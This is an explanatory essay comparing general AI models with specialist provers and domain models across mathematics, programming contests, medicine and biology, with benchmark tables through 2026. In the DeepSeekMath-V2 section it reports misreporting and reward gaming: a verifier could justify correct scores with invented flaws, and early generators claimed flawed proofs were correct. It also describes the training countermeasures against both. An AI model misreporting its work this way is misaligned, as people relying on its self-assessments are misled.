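The most useful comparison between AlphaProof and general models uses 100 statements with known answers from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a Google DeepMind collection of mostly research mathematics written in Lean. The last row comes from Moalla and colleagues, and the others come from Google DeepMind.

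| System | Type | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without Lean tools | General model | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5, without Lean tools | General model | 39% |
| Leanstral 1.5, with Lean tools | Specialist | 38% |
| AlphaProof | Specialist | 49% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | Gemini 3.1 Pro with AlphaProof | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5, with Lean tools | General model | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in h1 | General model | 78% |

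AlphaProof beat every general model that had to answer without Lean, but lost to the strong ones that could use it. The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaProof, which ran without its test-time training and is very small by current standards. Smaller models are no longer necessarily cheaper to use, though, as DeepSeek V4 Flash in h1 matched AlphaProof's result for less than an estimated 30 cents per problem. The problem set is also easier than it sounds, since half of the statements are textbook results or simple checks of definitions, and an audit found that at least 14 didn't quite match what their authors intended.

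#### Does AlphaProof still add anything?

AlphaProof Nexus, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2026, comes close to an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* describes four versions. In the simplest, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes proofs and reads Lean's error messages. The second can also use AlphaProof to fill gaps, and the third keeps a population of proof outlines and develops the most promising. The full version combines all of these features and solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

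Google DeepMind later found that the simplest version, with enough repeated attempts, could match the full one for less money. Moalla and colleagues compared both with h1 on five of the Erdős problems, using the same Gemini model:

| System | Success rate | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| Full AlphaProof Nexus | 76% | $317 |
| Simplest version, three attempts | 75% | $191 |
| h1, one long attempt | 82.5% | $121 |

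The specialist prover seems to have added little on these problems. But Moalla and colleagues could only include problems that all three systems had solved at least once, which excluded Erdős Problem 125. The full AlphaProof Nexus solved that problem, while Lean timed out on all 16 of h1's attempts. AlphaProof or the population of outlines may still help on a few very hard problems.

Across 707 benchmark problems, Moalla and colleagues found only two that a more elaborate system solved but h1, using a comparable model, did not. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in h1, later solved one of the two.

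#### How much the tools matter

General models need good access to Lean to get these results. On 100 Putnam problems, Gemini 3 Flash solved 69 in h1 but only 49 without the tools for searching Mathlib and testing fragments. With the same $20 limit per problem, it solved 18 in a rival system that made it rewrite the entire proof after each round of feedback.

These results relied on Lean, which is specialist software, and Lean tactics such as nlinarith find parts of proofs by themselves. The results therefore wouldn't meet the standard of the chess benchmarks, which would require a general model to win alone. Still, Lean helps a language model much less than Stockfish would, because the model has to find the argument instead of just copying an engine's move.

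### The companies that build provers

By 2026 many companies known for theorem proving were using other developers' general models. Numina's prover solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, and *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes it as a set of Lean tools attached to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. Math Inc.'s OpenGauss gives Claude Code written instructions for planning, proving and reviewing. Aarhus University, where AlphaProof Nexus co-author Gergely Bérczi works, says that the strongest provers, formal and informal, are typically built around leading general models.

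Harmonic trained its own prover, Aristotle, but its customers now use general models for some of the mathematical reasoning. In January 2026 Aristotle produced a Lean proof of Erdős Problem 728 from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the problem as the first Erdős problem recognised as solved autonomously by AI with no earlier solution in the literature. Aristotle has struggled with longer work. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that when Aristotle was given two research papers to formalise, it left the deepest parts of both unproved after 40 hours on one and 24 on the other. The paper's own system completed both.

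Some companies still train specialist systems. ByteDance taught Seed-Prover 1.5 to use Lean's tools during reinforcement learning, and it solved 11 of the 12 2025 Putnam problems within nine hours. Mistral's Leanstral 1.5 is a small model that anyone can download. Axiom has one of the best records, with full marks on both the 2025 Putnam and the 2026 Olympiad. Logical Intelligence's Aleph Prover eventually solved every PutnamBench problem, at about $74 each. With a few extra attempts, h1 with GPT-5.5 also solved them all, at about $18 each.

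Specialists also have trouble outside the mathematics they trained on. *LeanCat* (2025) tested provers on category theory, an abstract field far from contest problems. A GPT-5.2 agent with at most four rounds of corrections beat specialised provers given 32 attempts, and the paper suggests that the specialists had overfitted to olympiad-style problems. General models may also move more easily between formal languages. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) argues that these models have no strong bias towards Lean, the only formal language most specialists learned.

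*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) raises the question of whether formal proof is still worth the trouble if general models can write rigorous proofs in prose. The best reason to continue is that AI now produces mathematics faster than people can check it. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about polynomials, appeared in 2026, and a Lean proof confirmed it against a statement already in *Formal Conjectures*. OpenAI also supplied a Lean proof with its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Lean has become more useful as general models have improved, even though those models have overtaken most of the provers built specially for it.

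## General reasoning models at the Mathematical Olympiad and in research mathematics

In July 2025 two language models reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad without using a formal language. OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental model had scored 35 of the 42 points. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of Gemini Deep Think. Both models worked within the students' limit of 4.5 hours a session and solved the first five problems but not the sixth.

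### The 2025 scores

The contest's coordinators marked Gemini's proofs by the same criteria as the students', according to Luong and Lockhart. OpenAI arranged its own marking. Three former medallists graded each proof independently and agreed unanimously on the scores, according to Alexander Wei, who led the OpenAI team (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). OpenAI published the proofs, so anyone could check them. Only Google had officially entered the contest (Axios, 2025, *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*).

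The minimum score for gold that year was 35. Of the 630 students, 26 scored higher, including five who got full marks, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025).

The models available to the public that month did far worse. MathArena, a project that tests language models on new competitions, had each model write 32 solutions to each problem and pick the best one for human graders to mark. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 13 points, six short of a bronze medal. The graders found logical errors, unfinished arguments and invented theorems, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reported. The project's paper, *MathArena* (2025), later put the top score at just under 40%, or about 16 points.

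#### An unusually lopsided exam

The 2025 problems were poorly suited to measuring progress. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale where 25 is medium and 50 is "brutal". Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives the ratings for the six problems as 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. In 2024 AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40, and in May 2025 Gemini Deep Think had solved one rated 30. No problem in the 2025 exam was rated between 25 and 50, so the results could not show whether language models had caught up with AlphaProof. Epoch AI was more impressed by the language models' reliability, since each could submit only one answer per problem and made no logical errors in five long proofs.

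Problem 1, for example, involved a triangle of dots with n dots along each side, and n different lines that together pass through every dot. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle. The models had to work out how many of the n lines can be sunny.

There are 3(n − 1) dots around the edge. A line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two of them, so n such lines cover at most 2n. When n is 4, that is eight of the nine dots, and the shortfall grows with n. So when n is 4 or more, at least one line must run along a side. That line isn't sunny, and removing it with its dots leaves the same puzzle with one line fewer. Repeating this reduces every larger case to n = 3, which is small enough to check by hand and gives an answer of 0, 1 or 3 sunny lines.

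This was the easiest problem for people, but none of the public models solved it in MathArena's test. The experimental models solved it, but they wrote paragraphs of algebra to justify shrinking the triangle, a step Evan Chen justified in one sentence. Epoch AI thinks they lacked the spatial intuition to see this step and needed the extra thinking time to find another way.

### How a model learns to write proofs

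Developers first trained reasoning models on questions with short answers that a computer can check against the correct ones. In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, for example, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. This method doesn't work for proof problems, which have no final answer to check. It also rewards a model even when it reaches the right number by bad reasoning.

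AlphaProof avoided this difficulty by writing its proofs in Lean. OpenAI and Google needed some way to reward good proofs in prose, and neither has described its method in detail. Noam Brown of OpenAI said only that the team had developed new techniques for "hard-to-verify tasks". Luong and Lockhart mention new reinforcement learning techniques without explaining them.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a full training method four months later. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a language model to grade proofs and then used its grades as rewards.

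They began with 17,503 contest problems, mostly from olympiads and team selection tests. A language model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier, a model that grades proofs, learned to predict these scores. If a mathematician gave a proof the score s and the verifier gave it s′, the verifier's reward was

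1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier trained this way can earn its reward by giving a bad proof the correct score of 0 but justifying it with a flaw that isn't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws were real and serious enough to justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate.

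The model that writes the proofs, called the generator, also had to grade itself. Early versions tended to declare their own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes. In the final version, the generator writes a proof and then an honest assessment of it, and its reward is

reward = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

The quality of the self-assessment is again 1 − |s′ − s|, multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating. The table shows the rewards when that rating is a perfect 1.

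| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A generator never gains by presenting a failed proof as correct. It gets some reward for admitting the failure, and the most for finding and fixing its mistakes before it finishes. OpenAI's model may have learned something similar, since it offered no solution to Problem 6, and Wei said that it "knew" it didn't have a correct one.

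As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new examples to learn from. Shao and colleagues had the verifier examine each new proof many times and write a report each time. The proof got the lowest score in any report if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports that gave that score. If no report found a real flaw, the proof got a 1. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced the human graders entirely.

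The weakness of this training is that the verifier is itself a language model. AlphaProof's proofs had to pass Lean's checks, whereas this training rewards any proof the verifier accepts, including those with kinds of mistakes it regularly misses. Experts' spot checks found that the automatic grades agreed well with human judgement, which is reassuring but a much weaker guarantee than Lean provides.

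### Hours of work on a single problem

The other half of the method is test-time compute. Brown said that OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1 thought for seconds, while the Olympiad model thought for hours. Sheryl Hsu, another member of the team, told Scientific American that the extra time brought "surprising gains".

DeepSeekMath-V2 uses its time on each hard problem to write 64 proofs and check each one 64 times, which makes 4,096 checks before it revises anything. It then pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight reports from the checks on that proof, preferably ones that found a flaw, and writes a revised proof for each pair, producing 512 new proofs. The cycle repeats until one proof passes all 64 checks, up to a maximum of 16 times.

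With this procedure, the model solved the first five problems of the 2025 Olympiad, the same five that Gemini and OpenAI's model solved. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked the final proofs.

#### Gold level without further training

A much simpler procedure worked with models that were already public. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, did no training at all. They gave one model a series of instructions:

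1. Write a solution, and admit it if the solution is incomplete.
2. Review the solution and improve it.
3. Acting as a strict grader, go through it step by step and list every problem.
4. Check the list and delete any complaint that is mistaken.
5. Correct the solution and return to step 3.

The procedure accepts a solution once it has passed the grader five times, and rejects it if serious problems keep coming back.

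The grader has to separate critical errors from gaps in the justification. As one example of a critical error, Huang and Yang give concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D. With 5 > 4 and 3 > 0, that would make 2 greater than 4. The grader must not rely on anything that follows from such an error. If it finds only a gap, it notes the gap, assumes the step is true and checks the rest.

Part of the benefit comes from letting the model think for longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per request, and it almost always ran out on an Olympiad problem. Each further step let it use up to another 32,768.

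Huang and Yang report that the procedure solved five of the six problems with each of three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and GPT-5. The same models had scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% in MathArena's test, which already allowed 32 attempts per problem. More attempts alone therefore can't explain the improvement, and much of it must have come from finding and repairing mistakes.

Epoch AI noted in August 2025 that nobody had independently verified this result, and that Huang and Yang hadn't registered their method before the contest. Better evidence comes from a university competition held after they published their code. MathArena ran the procedure itself, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 human contestants. Without the procedure, it scored 57.7% and came 92nd.

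Repeated checking has limits, though, because the checks all come from the same model. A mistake that the model doesn't recognise will pass every check, whether there are five or 64. If the checks were independent and each missed a certain mistake 30% of the time, all five would miss it only 0.2% of the time.

### How general were the 2025 models?

OpenAI said that its model was general. Wei said that the team had succeeded "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" but through general advances in reinforcement learning and test-time compute. Brown contrasted the model with Go and poker programs, which researchers spend years developing to master a single domain. Jerry Tworek, a colleague, wrote on X that the model had received "very little IMO-specific work".

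However, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), Brown also wrote that progress over the previous months had involved "collecting, curating, and training on high-quality math data". The team's statements can all be true, because a general method can learn from specialised data, as AlphaZero's did, and Brown said that the data would go into future models too. But OpenAI didn't release the experimental model, so the public couldn't find out what else it could do.

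Ernest Davis, who once narrowly missed the US Olympiad team, compared the style of OpenAI's proofs to that of an unpractised speaker who keeps muttering reassurances. Google's proofs were smooth enough for a textbook. OpenAI's model wrote good mathematics in strange prose, perhaps because it had lost some of its general polish during training, or perhaps because it was unfinished.

Google was more open about the extra training, example solutions and hints it had given Gemini. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* makes the fair point that human contestants get far more preparation than this. But judging whether a general model can replace a specialist would require Gemini's score without this help, which Google hasn't published.

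DeepSeekMath-V2 is more specialised than either. Its developers started from a general model and trained it to write and grade proofs. On the easier half of a benchmark of 60 Olympiad-style problems, it outscored the version of Gemini that had won gold, and on the harder half it was competitive. DeepSeek's own experts graded its proofs, so a small difference in scores could be due to the marking. Even so, developers in late 2025 could apparently improve a general model's performance in mathematics by specialising it.

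Huang and Yang's result is the best evidence from 2025 that the general models themselves could solve Olympiad problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a public product that people used for all sorts of work, and Huang and Yang adapted it only by giving it instructions. Those instructions mentioned the Olympiad, but any user could have typed them.

### Tao's warning about test conditions

Terence Tao, a Fields Medallist who won Olympiad gold as a boy, warned against "overly simplistic apples-to-apples comparisons" between AI results, or between AI and students. He asked people to imagine a team leader who bends the rules by giving the students several days for each problem, rewriting the questions in a more convenient form, or allowing textbooks and proof software. The leader might also let the six students work together, steer them away from unproductive approaches, or submit only the best of their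 six solutions. If the team did badly, the leader might withdraw it without reporting that it had taken part. Under such conditions, students who would normally struggle to win bronze might reliably win gold.

Several of these changes apply to the AI results. In 2024, AlphaProof had human translators, Lean, and days to work on some problems. Gemini had hints and worked on many solutions at once. OpenAI ruled out tools and internet access, but it hasn't said how many attempts its model made or how it chose among them. Because OpenAI hadn't entered, it could also have withheld a bad result. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose methods the company hadn't disclosed beforehand.

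Official grading removes only some of these doubts. Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO, said the organisers could not validate the methods, the amount of computation, or whether people had helped. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl likened choosing the best of many attempts to letting several students work separately and hand in only the best solution among them. She concluded that comparing the models with students wasn't entirely fair.

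*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* replies that such details matter for ranking AI systems against each other, but that nearly all high-school students would score zero even with most of the advantages Tao describes. It also argues that AI systems can run many attempts at once in real use, so there is no reason to forbid it.

That reply is right about what the models can do, but it doesn't help much with comparing general models to specialists, which is the kind of comparison Tao warned about. For someone choosing between AlphaProof and Gemini, AlphaProof's need for translators and its long waits are real drawbacks. General hints hardly matter, because a user can write them once and reuse them for every problem.

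### Perfect scores in July 2026

At the next Olympiad, in Shanghai, AI systems got full marks for the first time. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks. The gold threshold fell from 35 points to 29, which suggests that the problems were harder for people than the 2025 problems.

#### Graded by the organisers

The Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote, said its language model dots-note-3.0 had scored 42. According to an AFP report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit their solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the solutions went to the IMO's organisers for grading. Huawei announced a perfect score for its system Celia at about the same time.

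Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Xiaohongshu's model was the lightest of a family of three. A company hardly known for AI research had therefore beaten Google's and OpenAI's 2025 scores with its smallest model. The larger two, jazz and aria, are for other uses and budgets.

#### Tests outside the contest

Other perfect scores came from people who ran the problems themselves. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and Axiom Math, and reported 42 points for each. Axiom specialises in mathematics, while the other three companies make general models.

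Anthropic described its own test in much more detail in the system card for Claude Opus 5, a general model. It gave Claude no tools and no procedure like Huang and Yang's, only an instruction to write a rigorous proof. Claude wrote four solutions to each problem. Three language models, two of them also Claude models, judged the solutions independently, and all three accepted all 24. Human experts then marked one solution per problem, which Anthropic had picked in advance, and gave each seven out of seven.

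Getting all 24 attempts right is strong evidence of reliability, because if Claude had a 90% chance of success on each attempt, it would do so only about 8% of the time. One attempt ran out of space and Anthropic reran it with less thinking, which is a small departure from exam conditions. The main weakness of this evidence is that Anthropic chose the graders.

GPT-5.6 Sol's Lean proofs of the same six problems didn't depend on who graded them, so generous marking can't explain all the high scores of general models in 2026.

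Claude's result also largely settles the argument over whether the 2025 models were general. The model that got full marks is one Anthropic also tested on software engineering, chemistry, legal work and using a computer. It had surely trained on a lot of mathematics, but Anthropic didn't need a special version for the contest.

### Research mathematics in late 2026

An Olympiad problem has a known solution that a good student can find in an afternoon. Riehl pointed out in 2025 that a research problem may take nine years instead of nine hours, and that the language models she had tried were often subtly wrong at the edge of her field. She wanted AI systems to write proofs that a computer could check.

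On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, says where a certain function equals zero, and it gives the best possible control over how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) says that this is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written.

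Alpöge published no ordinary paper, because written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists what the Lean community had to check:

- whether the formal statement means the same as the Riemann hypothesis
- whether the code compiles
- whether it proves that statement
- whether it exploits a bug in Lean itself

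The community used several independent proof checkers and a day later announced "full confidence" in the proof, as Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reported. The statement checked was already in Mathlib, so Alpöge was unlikely to have proved something subtly different.

A general model produced the proof with substantial guidance from an expert, and a formal checker verified it. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge spent months working with Claude and guiding it. The same report contrasts this with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

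On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written in prose by a person, Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Checking 17 million lines of Lean took a day, but experts could spend years checking a prose proof of that length.

The Navier–Stokes problem followed a similar course. OpenAI, another developer of general models, published its solution and Lean proof in September. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result.

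It is harder to judge how well general models do research without a formal check. The First Proof project, run by a team of leading mathematicians, tests the models on batches of ten research problems. In the second batch, the best model got six or seven "basically right", according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

Lean is a specialist program, but it doesn't search for proofs or learn from them, and nobody worries that it will become dangerous. Its success isn't evidence for specialist AI systems, though it is a good example of narrow software that general models haven't replaced.

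### What an Olympiad can show

The table puts the contest results side by side. The gold threshold was 29 points in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026.

| Year | System | Form of input | Time | Score | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (specialists) | Formal languages, translated by people | Up to three days a problem | 28 | Two mathematicians, for Google DeepMind |
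| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (adapted general model) | English | 4.5 hours a session | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | English | 4.5 hours a session | 35 | Three former medallists, for OpenAI |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (language model) | The contest's questions | A set limit | 42 | IMO organisers, according to Xiaohongshu |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (general model) | Ordinary language | Up to 256,000 tokens a solution | 42 | Three language models and human experts, for Anthropic |

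An exam can show that a general model is good enough for a job that used to need a specialist one. By July 2026, general models were clearly good enough for Olympiad mathematics. A user could give one a problem in ordinary language, without having it translated first, and expect a correct proof.

Olympiad scores can't show that general models are better than specialists, especially now that several systems have full marks. A far stronger specialist would get the same 42 points. Even in 2025, Gemini, OpenAI's model, DeepSeekMath-V2 and the formal prover Aristotle all solved the same five problems and failed on the same one.

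The scores also don't show why general models improved so quickly. Aristotle, whose network was more than 60 times as large as AlphaProof's, matched the general models in 2025 while writing its proofs in Lean. This suggests that AlphaProof was held back partly by its size, although Aristotle's ability to reason in ordinary language may also have helped it. Companies trained their general models on large amounts of carefully chosen mathematics, which may have contributed more than the models' breadth did. The companies that built the best general models also had more money than most developers of specialist systems, and none of them has published the full cost of its Olympiad result.

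To separate these causes, a developer would have to train two copies of one base model with equal computation, one only on mathematics and the other on mathematics and everything else. If the broad copy wrote better proofs, that would be evidence that generality itself helps. DeepSeek specialised its own general model in mathematics, but it didn't train a broad copy with the same amount of computation for comparison.

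## Comparisons in programming, medicine, science and computer vision

The general models that overtook specialists in mathematics were mostly also newer and larger, so it is hard to tell how much their generality helped. Some comparisons in other fields are better controlled, because the specialised model was made from the general one or both were trained on the same data.

### A specialist programmer and its successor

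The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the programming counterpart of the Mathematical Olympiad. Contestants write programs to solve six problems worth 100 points each. Every problem has subtasks of varying difficulty, and a program earns points for each subtask whose hidden tests it passes. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem.

For the 2024 contest, OpenAI turned its general reasoning model o1 into a specialist called o1-ioi. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI continued o1's reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and then designed a contest strategy by hand:

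1. The model writes 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. It also writes random test inputs. The system runs every program on 256 of them and groups the programs that give identical outputs.
3. The system ranks the groups, with penalties for errors and for failing the contest's public tests. OpenAI tuned these penalties on problems from earlier contests.
4. The system submits the top program from the best group for each subtask in turn, starting with the hardest.

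OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, its next general reasoning model, without this strategy. o3 wrote 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that took the most computation.

| System | Submissions allowed per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, programs chosen at random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, contest strategy | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
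| o3 | 50 | 395.64 |

In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile and below the gold threshold of about 360. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that with 10,000 submissions the model passed that threshold "even without any test-time selection strategy". So o1-ioi could write gold-level programs but couldn't identify which of its programs were good enough.

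o3 was much better at checking its own work. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote an extra program that simply tried every possibility. Such a program is too slow for the real tests but easy to get right, so o3 could run both programs on tiny inputs and see whether they agreed. In one published example, the inputs were random strings of up to four letters. o3 picked up this habit during reinforcement learning, without anyone designing it.

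The comparison is confounded because o3 was newer, and OpenAI had given it more reinforcement learning and fresher training data. It was also tested after the contest, although OpenAI checked that the problems weren't in its training data. The result shows that a newer general model beat an older specialist, but not that general training beats specialised training for the same effort.

Comparing o1-ioi with o1 itself is fairer. Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, rates its users on a scale like Elo. In simulated contests, o1 reached 1673. The extra training raised this to 1807, rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised it to 2092, and the full strategy raised it to 2214. Specialisation therefore added 541 points, three quarters of which came from the hand-designed selection. Within months, OpenAI's next general model, o3, reached 2724.

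OpenAI didn't train a special model for the 2025 contest. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* reports that a group of general reasoning models reached gold level under the same time and submission limits as the students. According to Noam Brown, the best of them was the same experimental model, unmodified, that had just reached gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that the model was more general than its mathematics results alone could show.

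### Contest training for a small model and a large one

Hand-designed strategies are still useful for weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold level on the 2025 IOI problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. Like o1-ioi's strategy, theirs generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour and ranked the groups.

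Much of the same Nvidia team then tested what specialised training adds. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained two of Nvidia's general models, Nemotron-3-Nano (30 billion parameters) and Nemotron-3-Ultra (550 billion), on programming contests. The table shows the models' average single-attempt scores on the 2025 IOI problems, alongside those of two general models from other companies.

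| Model | Without contest training | With contest training |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 21.7% | 48.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 45.5% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.3% | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.0% | – |

After contest training, Nano beat a version of Ultra that had not yet had that training. Ultra is a general model from the same family with 18 times as many parameters, so this is the best evidence here in favour of specialists. But Nano still lost to the best general models. Contest training also helped Ultra, the stronger model, far less than Nano, adding 5 points instead of 27, although Ultra got less of it.

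Both specialists depended on a general model for their training. DeepSeek-V4-Flash generated 1.2 million examples of its reasoning on the practice problems for Nano to imitate. Training on these examples raised Nano's score from 21.7% to 46.7%, and reinforcement learning afterwards added less than two points. Reinforcement learning without the examples raised the score only to 24.9%. A developer without a general model would have missed nearly all of the improvement, at least with this training budget.

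For the 2026 contest, Nvidia trained a version of Ultra on reasoning generated by GLM-5.2, a better teacher model. This version scored 59.4% on the 2025 problems, below GLM-5.2's 66.0%. In the contest, it used a strategy called GenCorrect, which began with four rounds for each problem. In each round, it wrote 200 programs, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used their scores to write better ones. It then wrote 1,000 programs for the last ten submissions.

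The system ran during the contest, before the problems were public, and scored 535.4 out of 600. The best human contestant scored 498.27. Ficek and colleagues believe no AI system had previously outscored the top contestant on an IOI problem set. The organisers didn't supervise the run, which used up to 760 Nvidia processors at once. Later runs with the standard form of GenCorrect averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the changes made for the contest may not have helped.

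That result shows how good a specialised system can be, but not that a specialist was necessary. To find out, somebody would have to give GLM-5.2 the same problems, strategy and number of processors.

### Medical models and the models they came from

Developers often make a medical model by training a general language model further on medical material. Comparing the two is unusually fair because they have the same size and basic design.

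*CareMedEval dataset* (Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues, 2025) tested three such pairs on 534 questions from real and practice exams for French medical students. In these exams, students read a research article and judge its methods, statistics and limitations. Each question has five options, and several can be correct. The table shows the share of questions for which a model chose all the correct options and no others.

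| General model | Score | Medical version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.10 | Qwen2.5-3B-GRPO-medical-reasoning | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.19 | II-Medical-8B | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.27 | MedGemma 27B | 0.28 |

Bonzi and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether these differences could be due to chance. The test considers only the questions that one model of a pair got right and the other got wrong. If each model got about half of those right, there is no evidence that either is better. The only statistically significant difference was between Qwen3-8B and II-Medical-8B, and the medical model was worse.

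Letting a model reason before answering made more difference than medical training, raising Qwen3-8B's score from 0.19 to 0.35. Using a better general model also helped more than medical training did. GPT-4.1 scored 0.49 without writing out any reasoning, though it isn't matched with the medical models for size.

The test may be a little unfair to the medical models. Many questions are about statistics and research methods, where medical knowledge helps less than in diagnosis. The instructions also called for only the letters of the answers, which may have handicapped any model whose medical training had trained it to reason before answering.

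Other studies disagree about whether medical training helps. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, 2024) compared ten medical language models with their base models. On questions about clinical notes, the medical version was better in 26.7% of cases, tied in 16.7% and was significantly worse in 56.7%. By contrast, *Medmarks* (2026) found that medical versions beat their base models on most of its health datasets.

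The two studies tested different models, and *Medmarks* left out some medical models as severely outdated, so developers may have got better at medical training. But one of the improvements in *Medmarks* may have little to do with medicine. Baichuan-M2 won 55.2% of its comparisons with other models, against 50.0% for the model it came from, Qwen 2.5 32B. Baichuan-M2 is a reasoning model and Qwen 2.5 32B isn't, which may explain the difference.

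Medical training can probably help, but not reliably. These studies also concern exam questions and written notes, so their results may not carry over to reading scans or treating patients.

### Two models trained on the same biological data

One comparison in biology is between a general model and a specialist trained on the same data. Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern-S1-Pro is a trillion-parameter language model that handles general tasks and more than 100 scientific ones. Biology-Instruction is a smaller model specialised in biological sequences such as DNA and proteins. According to *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), the larger model learned from Biology-Instruction's dataset, which was reworded to read more fluently without changing the biological information.

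Intern-S1-Pro, a general model, averaged 52.45 on 21 tasks, compared with 39.24 for the specialist Biology-Instruction. The specialist scored higher on four of the tasks, including sorting RNA molecules into families, where it scored 63.09 to the general model's 34.50.

The results varied widely between tasks. In predicting how brightly a protein glows, Intern-S1-Pro scored 78.14 and the specialist 2.57. In predicting what kind of reaction an enzyme speeds up, the scores were 72.70 and 19.79. These two tasks account for nearly half of the total difference. On the other 19, the general model led by about eight points on average.

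Size is the most serious confound, because Biology-Instruction might have done just as well with a trillion parameters. Intern-S1-Pro was also newer, had better-worded data and had trained on a great deal of other science. *Intern-S1-Pro* credits both the model's size and its stronger general reasoning, but the experiment can't separate their effects. Biology-Instruction is also a language model, so beating it doesn't show that Intern-S1-Pro would beat the best dedicated program for each task.

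The same paper shows that general ability wasn't enough without the biological data. On the benchmark that accompanies Biology-Instruction, Intern-S1-Pro scored 52.5. Four other general models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 6.2 and 12.0, although several of them were better than Intern-S1-Pro at mathematics and programming.

The developers found that mixing scientific data directly with ordinary text could make the model worse, so they kept the two apart during training by giving each its own standard instructions. ScaleZero, the descendant of MuZero that plays many games, had needed a similar separation between tasks.

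### Thirty-four visual tasks

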